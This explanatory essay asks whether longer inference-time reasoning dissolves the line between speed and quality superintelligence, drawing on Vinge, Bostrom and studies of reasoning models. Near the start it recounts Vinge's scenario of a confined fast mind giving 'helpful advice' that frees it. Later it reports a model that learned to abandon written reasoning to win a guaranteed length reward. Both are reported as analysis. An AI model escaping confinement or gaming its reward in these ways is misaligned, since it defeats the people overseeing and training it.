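# Does inference-time reasoning dissolve the distinction between speed and quality superintelligence?

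## What do speed and quality superintelligence mean?

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds across many fields. A chess program does not qualify, because it beats people only at chess. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and since the 1990s writers on the subject have tended to distinguish two ways a machine could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence, whatever its speed, can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. The two were easy to tell apart while the discussion was hypothetical. Since 2024, however, AI companies have been selling systems that tend to give better answers if they spend longer on a question, and speed and quality are harder to separate in such systems.

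### Vinge's dog

The mathematician Vernor Vinge drew an early version of the distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), while arguing that superhuman machines could not be safely confined. Eric Drexler had suggested that people could keep such machines behind rules or physical barriers and still use their results safely. Vinge thought this would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes with only a limited data link to the outside, and with jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Vinge thought that after some years of their own time, the prisoners would come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free.

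Vinge called this prisoner's advantage "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-level mind that runs faster. The advantage is still enough for the prisoner to escape. Vinge also guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million-to-one speedup is tens of thousands of years of its own time.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean something more than a human-level mind running faster. He admitted that he could not say precisely what, and offered a comparison instead. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The implied answer is no. The dog would have many more experiences, but they would not teach it algebra. A sped-up human might likewise be unable to reach the insights of a strongly superhuman mind.

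Vinge gave no argument for the "no", and the comparison relies on the reader's sense of what dogs are like. He added in brackets that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" before being sped up might be another matter. So for Vinge the obstacle was the structure of the dog's mind, and speed could help a good deal once that had changed. In a shorter version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he kept the dog but left out the rewiring. In both versions, he complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictures only the weak kind.

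### Bostrom's three forms

The terms in use today come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Chapter 3 divides superintelligence into three forms: speed, collective and quality.

A speed superintelligence is what Vinge called weak superhumanity, though Bostrom reserves the term for minds that are faster than humans by several factors of ten. His example, in a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation that copies a human brain closely enough to behave as the brain would. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Events outside the computer would seem very slow to it. Bostrom wrote that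 if a human friend dropped a teacup, the fast mind could watch it sink towards the carpet for several hours. At ten thousand times human speed, the fall would actually seem to last a little over an hour, since a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from table height. Such a mind would have good reason to stick to digital work, because other work would involve waiting for laboratories, factories and people.

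A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Firms and scientific fields already solve problems that no member could solve alone. As an example of a collective superintelligence, Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's rank, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them at once. Bostrom thought collectives do best on work that people can split into parts and check part by part, such as designing a space shuttle.

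*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single human brain, such as holding a real-time conversation. In 2014, Bostrom counted a collective as a superintelligence if it was large and capable enough. This was a change in his definition rather than in companies themselves, which shows that these categories are a way of sorting cases and that an author can redraw them when they stop being useful.

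The third form, quality superintelligence, is the hardest to illustrate because no examples exist. Bostrom explained it by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, ants live in large, orderly societies, and trainers have worked intensively with chimpanzees and dolphins. Yet none of these animals has complex structured language or makes long-term plans as people do. Neither computing power nor numbers can therefore be the whole explanation, and Bostrom attributed much of the difference to particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would surpass us in intelligence by at least as much as we surpass chimpanzees.

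His second approach was to consider people who lack one specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, yet may be normal in other respects. An ear for music evidently requires some dedicated circuitry as well as general intelligence. If so, there may be other talents that no human has the circuitry for, and that nobody misses because nobody has ever had them.

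Under Bostrom's definition, a quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a human mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book, omits that condition. It describes a system that can carry out intellectual tasks humans cannot manage in practice, and that need not be better or quicker at the things humans already do. This looser definition is better for comparing speed with quality because it does not include a minimum speed.

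### What the distinction was for

The same notes illustrate the idea with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Knowing how the baker improved tells a customer what to expect, and Bostrom wanted his three forms to tell us what to expect from machines. The forms bear on what a superintelligence could accomplish and how quickly one might arrive.

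Bostrom distinguished a system's direct reach, the set of tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which also includes tasks it could do by first building other systems. He argued that the three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because any one of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. A speed superintelligence that could not solve some problem might spend centuries of subjective time designing a quality superintelligence that could.

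Bostrom pointed out that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach as the three forms of superintelligence, provided that we can eventually build one of them. Equal indirect reach therefore doesn't determine how long a system would take to build another form, although he expected any of the three to do so much sooner than we could. The builder must also be able to keep working long enough to finish. Bostrom wondered in an endnote whether a human-like mind could work for thousands of subjective years without going mad or falling into a rut, which is close to Vinge's worry about burning out.

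The forms differ in their direct reach. Other things being equal, Bostrom expected a speed superintelligence to excel at long chains of serial steps, in which each step uses the result of the last, and a collective superintelligence to excel at work that can be divided. He did not rank the forms strictly, because much depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how much better the quality superintelligence is. But he thought quality was "in some vague sense" the most capable form, able to solve problems that are for practical purposes beyond the other two. For example, he suspected that an office building full of hack writers could not have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote largely alone. He suspected that some problems in science and strategy are like that novel, with parts so interdependent that nobody can solve or check them separately.

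The Proust example works better against collectives than against speed, because giving one hack a million times as long to revise is different from hiring a building full of hacks. Bostrom said only that a speed superintelligence would "perhaps" solve the problems that defeat a loose collective. The least settled part of his scheme is how much a single mind gains from more time.

Quality, unlike speed, also has no unit of measurement. The reading group notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only somewhat faster than one. The effect of ten times the quality is unclear, because there is no obvious way to multiply quality by ten. Any claim that either can substitute for the other therefore needs a common measure, such as the difficulty of the problems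 a system can solve.

The second use of the distinction concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his 2014 book, Bostrom (2009) suggested that human brainpower is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If machines lift that limit, it matters a great deal whether the change takes hours or decades, and the book considers both. In the short run, he argued, computing power grows roughly in line with spending. Moving a human-level program to faster computers gives a faster mind, and running it on more computers gives more minds. Adding computing power might also raise quality, he wrote, but that case was "less straightforward". People who think speed and numbers are enough for superintelligence can therefore expect it soon after human-level AI, as long as there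 is money for chips, while those who think it also needs higher quality have to ask where that quality will come from.

### Language models that work before they answer

Neither Vinge nor Bostrom was writing about today's AI systems, most of which are built around language models. A language model is a program that reads text and predicts how it continues. It handles text in tokens, units of about a short word each, so a long word may take up several. Given everything written so far, the model computes a probability for each token it could add, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred rounds of much the same calculation. The model stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers, which stay fixed while it answers.

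Developers set those numbers by training the model, which means running it over enormous quantities of text and adjusting the numbers little by little to improve its predictions. The computation this takes is called training compute, and the developer pays for it once. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, and somebody pays for it again with every question.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Asked for 17 times 24, a model without one has to produce the digits of the result immediately. A model with one can first write that 17 times 20 is 340 and that 17 times 4 is 68, then use those written results to get 408. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out such steps, chiefly by rewarding it when its final answer is right. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka warns against taking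 the name literally. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026), Raschka defines a reasoning model by its output, intermediate text that works through the question step by step, and leaves open whether anything in it resembles human reasoning. Similarly, when people say that a model "thinks longer", they mean that it generates more tokens before it answers.

Reasoning models reached the public on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 placed among the top 500 US students in a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and described how it had trained the model.

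Most developers now also let the user set a thinking budget, a number of tokens or an effort setting that limits how long the model works before it must answer. By July 2026, when Raschka surveyed the field, reasoning had become a standard part of new releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family came in three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each. A customer thus chose the model, which mostly reflects how its developer built and trained it, separately from how much inference compute to use on the question. The top setting, Ultra, used about as much effort as the one below it but split the work among four helper agents, a small collective in Bostrom's sense, to finish sooner.

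Suppose two copies of one reasoning model have ten minutes to solve a hard problem. One runs on hardware that produces 100 tokens a second and the other on hardware that produces 1,000, so the slow copy can write about 60,000 tokens of reasoning and the fast copy about 600,000. By Vinge's account, the two differ only in speed. Yet if longer reasoning gives better answers, the fast copy will solve problems that the slow copy gets wrong, and someone who saw only their answers would judge it more intelligent. Bostrom partly expected this, remarking in an endnote that the line between speed and quality blurs in AI systems that do not imitate the brain. The example raises the question of whether quality superintelligence is a separate kind of superintelligence or just speed superintelligence judged only by its answers.

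## How does a reasoning model turn speed into better answers?

A fast reasoning model gains its advantage over a slower copy of itself in two steps that people often conflate. It generates more tokens in the same amount of time, and the extra tokens make its answers more accurate.

The number of tokens is a matter of arithmetic:

tokens available = tokens per second × time allowed

In ten minutes, the slow copy can generate 60,000 tokens and the fast copy 600,000. How much the extra tokens improve accuracy depends on the model and the kind of question, and only testing can show it. Often, each doubling of the tokens adds roughly the same amount of accuracy. If each doubling adds five percentage points, the fast copy gains about 17 points, because going from 60,000 tokens to 600,000 takes about 3.3 doublings. If the slow copy answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, the fast one would answer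 about 77.

Five points is a round number chosen for illustration. *Mid-Think* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on 500 maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 86.3% to 94.4% as its average output grew from about 900 to 4,900 tokens, a little over three points per doubling. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

With five points per doubling, the gain in points is 5 × log₂(fast speed ÷ slow speed). The formula doesn't include the length of the deadline, so a tenfold speed advantage adds about 17 points whether the two copies have a minute or a day. The gain disappears if there is no deadline, because the slow copy can work for 100 minutes instead of ten, write the same 600,000 tokens and do just as well. Both copies have the same trained weights, so the fast one has no method that the slow one lacks.

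Companies now sell the same model at several speeds, so we can see what speed alone changes. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.6 Sol in a mode that runs up to 14 times faster than the standard service and writes up to 750 tokens a second, according to *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026). Cerebras, whose chips run the fast mode, compared the two services in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) on GDP-Val, a benchmark of office and professional tasks, with both at medium effort. The fast service finished 5.6 times sooner with no loss of quality. Cerebras has an interest in this result, but we should expect it, because extra speed at a fixed effort setting saves time without changing the answers.

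The gap between 14 and 5.6 probably arises because a model also runs programs, opens files and waits for results. If it wrote tokens 14 times faster and those other steps took as long as before, then they accounted for about 12% of the original time. Even infinitely fast writing would then have made the job only about nine times faster. Faster token generation therefore helps less with tasks that involve a lot of waiting. Bostrom similarly expected his fast mind to lose patience with laboratories and factories.

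Speed also costs money. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price per token. If a customer has a fixed deadline and plenty of money, fast mode allows up to 1.3 extra doublings of the token count, which would add between six and seven points at the rate in the example. A customer with plenty of time but a fixed budget would lose five points, because fast mode would halve the number of tokens they could buy.

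### A model beside a person

A rough guess from a 2024 online forum discussion is that a large model is 300 times faster than a human thinker. It assumed that the model writes about 100 tokens a second, 24 hours a day, while a person reasons at about one token a second for eight hours a day, so the ratio is 100 × 24 ÷ 8 = 300.

Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page of measurements by an independent testing firm, reports 103 tokens a second for the November 2026 model at its highest effort setting, which hardly changes the ratio of model speed to human speed. At the 750 tokens a second that OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode, the ratio is 2,250. A person who reasoned at the assumed rate for thirty days would get through 864,000 tokens. Fable 5.2 would need about two hours and twenty minutes to write that many, and GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode would need about 19 minutes.

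The human rate is the weak part of the estimate, because nobody has a good way to count human thought in tokens. People work out a great deal without putting it into words, and a model may write a page about something a person sees at a glance. The ratio compares only writing speeds, so the model may not finish a given piece of intellectual work 300 times sooner, or at all.

Developers use some of this speed to have models do more work on each task instead of finishing sooner. Fable 5.2 at its highest setting ranked first of 74 models on the firm's combined index of ability but was the second slowest of 73 on time per task. It took about 44 minutes per task on average, compared with 13 for the median comparable model, and wrote 275 million tokens during the tests, nearly four times the median.

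### Learning to use the tokens

A model with 600,000 tokens available often won't use them all, although the worked example assumed it would. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to keep its reasoning to a given length while it solved school-level maths word problems. It used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. The model drifted towards the length each problem seemed to need, and its accuracy was the same at every requested length.

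Raising a model's thinking limit does little more than asking it to think longer if it has no use for the extra tokens. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a limit of either 32,000 or 4,000 thinking tokens per request while it wrote programs for robots. The model used a median of 420 tokens per turn under the large limit and 387 under the small one, and it spent about 18,000 tokens in all on a first program under either limit. A tenfold increase in speed would not have improved those programs, because the model was already stopping well short of the limit.

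A developer must therefore train a model to use longer reasoning, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As Raschka explains, DeepSeek trained R1 on problems whose answers a computer can check. Algebra software can verify a mathematical result, and tests can show whether code works. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0.

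The model attempts the same problem several times, and the attempts differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. The checker scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's weights slightly, making the token choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. Over a great many such adjustments, any habit that tends to precede a right answer becomes more common. If attempts that recheck a doubtful line succeed more often, the model will check more often, even though checking itself isn't rewarded. DeepSeek tried including the intermediate text in the training signal and found that it didn't help. Rewarding the answers and their format was enough for the model to start explaining its steps, abandoning bad approaches and correcting itself.

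Since the reward depends only on the answer, this training doesn't reward brevity. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) reports the effect in a model that writes queries. Training for quality alone raised the model's quality score from 65.5% to 73.2%, and its median chain of thought grew from 52 to 62 tokens. The chain of thought stayed long even after quality had peaked.

The obvious remedy, subtracting from the reward for every token, can backfire badly, as the same researchers found. At first the penalty seemed to work well, with quality at 72.8% and a median chain of only six tokens. As training went on, the share of answers with any written reasoning fell from 72% to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%, below where it had started. The model learned to save tokens because doing so earned a guaranteed reward, whether or not the answer was good.

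One way around this is to penalize length less on harder problems, as *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) does. It measures a problem's difficulty by how many of the model's own attempts succeed. If two attempts in eight are right, a correct attempt might receive only a quarter of the full penalty, while on a problem the model always solves, it would receive the full penalty. The penalty applies only as an attempt nears the maximum length. Attempts that reach the maximum without finishing always receive the full penalty, so the model cannot gain by rambling until it is cut off. This gives the model a reason to learn which problems warrant a long chain.

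Effort settings come from the same kind of penalty. For the model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek put an effort level between 1 and 100 in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. During training, the model answered each question several times at each of several levels. DeepSeek compared answers only with others at the same level, and made the penalty per token shrink exponentially as the level rose.

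An invented example illustrates why this produces different behaviour at different settings. A right answer earns 1 point, and on a certain kind of problem a chain of 1,000 tokens gives the right answer 60% of the time and a chain of 8,000 tokens 80% of the time. The table shows the average reward for each chain length.

| Charge per 1,000 tokens | Short chain (1,000 tokens) | Long chain (8,000 tokens) |
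|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (low effort) | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.00 |
| 0.01 (high effort) | 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59 | 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 |

Training favours short chains of reasoning when the system prompt asks for low effort and long ones when it asks for high effort, so the model learns to match the length of its reasoning to the effort number in its instructions. DeepSeek found that requesting effort levels between those used in training produced reasoning of intermediate length. Its public service offers three presets, low, high and max, and "high" corresponds to 75 on the scale.

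An effort setting thus works more like a penalty on each token than a fixed number of tokens. *ORBIT* (2026) similarly distinguishes hard budgets, which cap tokens equally for every question, from effort modes, which let the model judge how many tokens each question needs. Neither control is defined in terms of time. A model that runs ten times faster at the same setting writes about as many tokens and finishes in a tenth of the time. The extra speed improves accuracy only if someone raises the setting and the model has learned to make good use of a longer chain of reasoning.

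### Why written steps add power

Writing out intermediate steps helps a language model partly because of the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer takes the results of the layer below, lets every position in the text draw on the positions before it, and passes new results upward. At the top, the model produces one token. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so it is the same for an easy question as for a hard one. In a single pass, the model can therefore do an enormous amount of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence.

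A model can get around the limit by writing tokens. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, which starts again at the first layer with that result available. A model with 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can use up to 50,000 layers of serial computation, compared with 50 for a model that answers immediately.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made this precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that apply AND, OR and NOT to true-or-false values. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. AC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input, if AND and OR gates can take any number of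 inputs and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. AC⁰ is too weak to include parity, the problem of telling whether a string of ones and zeros has an odd number of ones.

Li and colleagues considered transformers with a constant number of layers and constant-bit precision, meaning that they store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. They proved that without a chain of thought, these transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰. They also proved that with T steps of chain of thought, such transformers can solve any problem that circuits of size T can solve. In their notation:

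SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1]

Here n is the length of the input, and SIZE[T(n)] is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve. The right-hand side is the set of problems that transformers can solve in about T(n) written steps, with fixed precision and an embedding (the list of numbers that represents each token) whose length grows with the logarithm of n. T(n) can be any polynomial, such as n² or n³.

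In the proof, the transformer evaluates the circuit by writing the value of one gate per token. To compute each value, it reads the gate's two inputs from earlier in its own text and combines them in a single pass. A chain of a million gates therefore takes about a million tokens, but the transformer itself can stay shallow.

This works only if the tokens carry results and there are enough of them. Li and colleagues say their theory explains an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only dots, as many as the reasoning would have taken, did no better than a model that answered directly. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is about ten steps for an input of a thousand tokens, the transformer cannot solve problems outside AC⁰. Ten tokens with two possible values each make only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit could check them all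 at once and keep the one that fits.

Composing permutations shows how extra steps can help a model. For example, a model might be given a row of five cups and a stack of 1,000 cards, each with an instruction for rearranging the cups, and asked where the cups end up. The order of the cards matters, because swapping the first two cups and then moving the first cup to the end gives a different row from doing the same moves in the opposite order. With a chain of thought, the model can write down the row after each card, so each step needs only the last row and the next card.

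A model that answers immediately can take a shortcut by merging neighbouring cards in pairs, keeping their order, and then merging the results the same way. This would take ten rounds for 1,000 cards and twenty for a million, but the number of layers does not grow with the stack. The problem lies outside AC⁰, so no transformer with fixed depth and precision can solve it at every length without writing intermediate steps.

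Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the five-item version. The models solved the task well with a chain of thought, but without one they were right about 20% of the time in most cases, the same as guessing among five possibilities. A chain of thought contains the partial results as well as the answer, so it might have helped only by giving the training more information. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the partial results as an extra exercise, without being able to write them down and build on them. Those models still failed on long stacks, but the extra exercise was enough for inputs of moderate length when the task was adding numbers modulo 7, which a computer can do largely in parallel.

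### What the theorem does not show

The theorem shows which computations a transformer could perform with the right weights. It does not show that training finds those weights. In the experiments, the researchers wrote the correct chains by hand and trained the models to reproduce them, whereas a reasoning model that learns from right and wrong answers has to find useful steps itself. With a thousand cards, a model that doesn't yet keep track of the row will almost never give the right final arrangement, so it seldom earns the reward that would teach it to keep track.

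The theorem shows that for each problem, some transformer reaches the solution if it writes enough steps, and that transformer may even differ for each input length. It doesn't follow that one particular model, with fixed weights, can solve every problem if it writes for long enough. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys broader results of this kind, which prove that transformers with unlimited chains of thought can carry out any computation that any computer can. These proofs allow the transformer to be chosen to suit the task, which in Vinge's comparison is like rewiring the dog, whereas a faster chip gives the same dog more time.

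Some of the gap between transformers with and without a chain of thought also depends on an assumption. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists commonly let precision grow slowly with the length of the input. Without a chain of thought, transformers with this growing precision can solve only problems in TC⁰, a larger class whose circuits may also use gates that output the majority value of their inputs. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly, including the cups and cards, but nobody has proved it. Because all of these results concern inputs that grow without limit, they don't show how many cards a real model with a given number of layers can track without a chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such results to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

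A trained model also makes mistakes, unlike the transformer in the proof. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li et al., 2025) lists the build-up of errors among the main weaknesses of a plain chain of thought. If every step depends on the one before and a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake, and almost no chance of getting through 1,000. Extra speed would only bring such a model to its first mistake sooner. It can use a long chain if it catches and repairs its errors along the way, which depends on its training and not on its speed.

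## Can many short attempts replace one long line of thought?

A customer with ten times as many tokens can use them for one chain of thought ten times as long or for ten separate attempts of ordinary length. In the earlier example, ten slow copies running in parallel would write as many tokens in ten minutes as the fast copy, but only the fast copy could put them all into a single chain.

Ten slow copies are a small collective in Bostrom's sense, and enlarging a collective is much easier than speeding up a single mind. OpenAI's fast mode runs up to 14 times as fast as its standard service, whereas a customer can run thousands of copies at once if they can pay for them. If many short attempts worked as well as one long chain of thought, serial speed would hardly matter.

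### What repeated attempts buy

Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and that a right answer is easy to recognise, as when a test shows whether a program works. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Attempts (k) | p = 0.02 | p = one in a million |
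|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 87% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

A hundred attempts will solve most problems that the model gets right one time in fifty, but almost none that it gets right one time in a million. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an even chance of at least one success takes roughly 0.7/p attempts, which is 35 for the easier problems and about 700,000 for the harder ones.

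Extra attempts raise k, the number of tries, but don't change p, the chance that each try succeeds. A longer chain of thought can change p. If it raises p from one in a million to one in two, no practical number of short attempts will match it. If it raises p only from 2% to 3%, extra attempts are the better use of compute.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A model that scores 2% on a test might have a 2% chance on every question, in which case a hundred attempts at each would raise its score to 87%. Or it might always get the same 2% of the questions right and never the rest, and then more attempts would not raise its score.

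### When nobody can check the answer

Tests and proof checkers cover only some kinds of work. Without a checker, a common method is majority voting, which picks the answer that the most attempts agree on. This works when the right answer is the most common one, even if it falls far short of a majority. When a wrong answer is more common, voting lowers the chance of getting the right one.

For example, a model might give the right answer to a question 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, with its other answers scattered. A single attempt is right 30% of the time. A vote among a hundred attempts is right only about 10% of the time, and a vote among a thousand almost never, because the wrong answer is more likely to win as the number of attempts grows. With a checker that can recognize the right answer, ten attempts would be enough to find it 97% of the time.

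In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how the number of attempts affects accuracy on individual questions. They collected 256 answers to each question from small language models, drew samples of up to 128, and took the most common answer in each sample. As the sample grew, accuracy rose towards 100% on some questions and fell towards zero on others. The number of attempts made no difference on questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Average accuracy over a whole test hides the declines, because gains on other questions commonly outweigh them.

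### Problems that need one long chain

The strongest case for long chains comes from a puzzle about finding a route. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a network as a list of links in random order, like a list of roads between towns. The network has two separate, identical parts. The model sees a starting town and two possible destinations, and must pick the only one it can reach. Guessing is right half the time, and the obvious way to do better is to follow the roads one after another.

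Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that one chain of thought can solve this puzzle if its length may grow as a fixed power of the number of towns. They also proved that a majority vote over chains of fixed length does barely better than guessing if the number of chains grows no faster than such a power. The second proof builds on the TC⁰ limit for transformers without a chain of thought. A chain of fixed length adds only a fixed number of steps, so each attempt stays within TC⁰. Taking the vote needs little more than a majority gate, which TC⁰ circuits already have, so the combined attempts stay within TC⁰ too.

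The second half of the result depends on the assumption that TC⁰ does not contain every problem in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Route-finding of this kind is in L. Most researchers believe the assumption, but nobody has proved it.

That theorem covers only chains of fixed length, and it doesn't establish the exponential gap in the paper's subtitle, *A Long Chain-of-Thought Can Be Worth Exponentially Many Short Ones*. Mirtaheri and colleagues show that gap in a simplified model where a chain can only look up the neighbours of one town at a time. The route has many stretches, each offering a short road and another twice as long, with nothing to show which is which. A chain a little over twice as long as the shortest route almost always reaches the end. A chain a little under one and a half times as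 long must pick the short road by luck at a large share of the junctions, and its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as the number of stretches grows. The number of such chains needed for a reliable vote therefore grows exponentially. The researchers say the simplified model fits their experiments, but they have not proved that real transformers obey its restriction.

The experiments used small four-layer transformers trained on networks of this kind, with dead ends added. Some models learned to write only the shortest route, and others to write out a full search, including wrong turns. With five stretches, the full-search model found a valid route every time and the shortest-route model never did. The shortest-route model could not identify the right road, so it did about as well as a random walker who never revisits a town. For d stretches, such a walker takes the shortest route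 with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)).

Repeated attempts quickly become impractical as the number of stretches grows. With three stretches, a single attempt has a 1 in 48 chance of finding the route, and a hundred attempts find it 88% of the time. The measured results for three stretches followed the repeated-attempt formula. With ten stretches, which the researchers did not test, the chance would be 1 in 786,432 for a single attempt and about 0.01% for a hundred attempts.

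Three larger reasoning models, with about 32 billion parameters each, showed the same pattern on a small version of the puzzle. They needed roughly a thousand tokens in one chain to do better than guessing, partly because they used many of those tokens to describe their approach. Voting among chains helped only once each chain was that long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar advantage for long chains in a task that involves no searching. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each common word in it a number between −99 and 99. It then receives a few words at a time, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total. The researchers provided both the knowledge and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps correctly.

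In one experiment, Gemma3 12B, a small open model, answered each turn many times without a chain of thought, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The number of attempts was set so that their total length matched the model's average chain of thought. Voting helped only slightly. A larger model that answered directly did better, and a chain of thought did much better still.

Adding up a list is in TC⁰, so in principle a transformer could do it without writing anything down. But when they answered directly, even the largest models in the study could not reliably handle more than about six words in one turn. GPT-5, with reasoning switched on, handled more than 2,100. The models need a long chain of thought here because of what they have learned, and a future model might do such sums without one. The researchers therefore repeated the test with sequences of matrix multiplications, which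 most theorists believe lie outside TC⁰. Without a chain of thought, the models could not multiply even two matrices.

### Why other studies favour many attempts

Several experiments from the same year suggest the opposite. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested small reasoning models trained on outputs from DeepSeek's R1. Whenever a model was about to end its chain of thought, the researchers replaced the end marker with the word "Wait" to make it continue. The smallest model scored 82% on school-level maths problems when allowed to stop by itself, after an average of 385 tokens. When it was made to continue to about 16,000 tokens, its score fell to about 70%. Using the same 16,000 tokens for separate attempts and taking a majority vote raised the score to about 92%.

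Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, used "Wait" or "Alternatively" to prompt several reasoning models to continue for 40 more rounds on competition maths problems. Fewer than 10% of the revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one. One 32-billion-parameter model kept its original wrong answer in 72% of cases, and two weaker models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Voting across several attempts worked better, with the 32-billion-parameter model scoring about 60% with two attempts per problem and 73% with sixteen.

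The two groups of studies covered different stages of the same process. A chain that stops halfway through a route or a sum has not reached an answer, and more length lets it finish. On the maths problems, the models already had a complete solution when the researchers inserted "Wait", so they used the extra tokens to reconsider it. A fresh attempt might start differently. Mirtaheri and colleagues expected this, concluding that once chains are long enough, extra attempts become the more efficient way to improve.

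How the chains become longer also matters. Ghosal and Zeng forced models to continue past the point where they had learned to stop. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried training a model on its own successful attempts, including the few in which it had taken a wrong path and recovered. After four rounds, its success rate on the three-stretch puzzle rose from 21% to 92%, and its chains grew longer without any instruction to write more.

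Later work supports the case against forced revision. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reviews methods in which a model sees its earlier answers as it writes each new one, and finds that none has been shown to beat separate attempts for models without special training. A common failure is that the model keeps repeating an earlier answer. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) likewise notes that, beyond some length, a single chain does worse than separate attempts with the same budget. Long chains also take more compute per token, because a transformer draws on everything it has written so far for each new token.

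### Teams of agents

Separate attempts are the simplest kind of collective, since the members never communicate. Developers also build teams of agents, language models that work on a task by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. These agents can divide the work or share what they find.

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using a hundred agents, all running the same 27-billion-parameter model. In each of the 12 tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, a program can score every attempt and only the best result counts. Each agent worked for 12 hours, either alone or in one of ten teams of ten whose members shared an online forum. The teams beat the lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, by 27% on average. They also beat a single team of a hundred on all four tasks where the researchers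 tried one, by between 8% and 30%.

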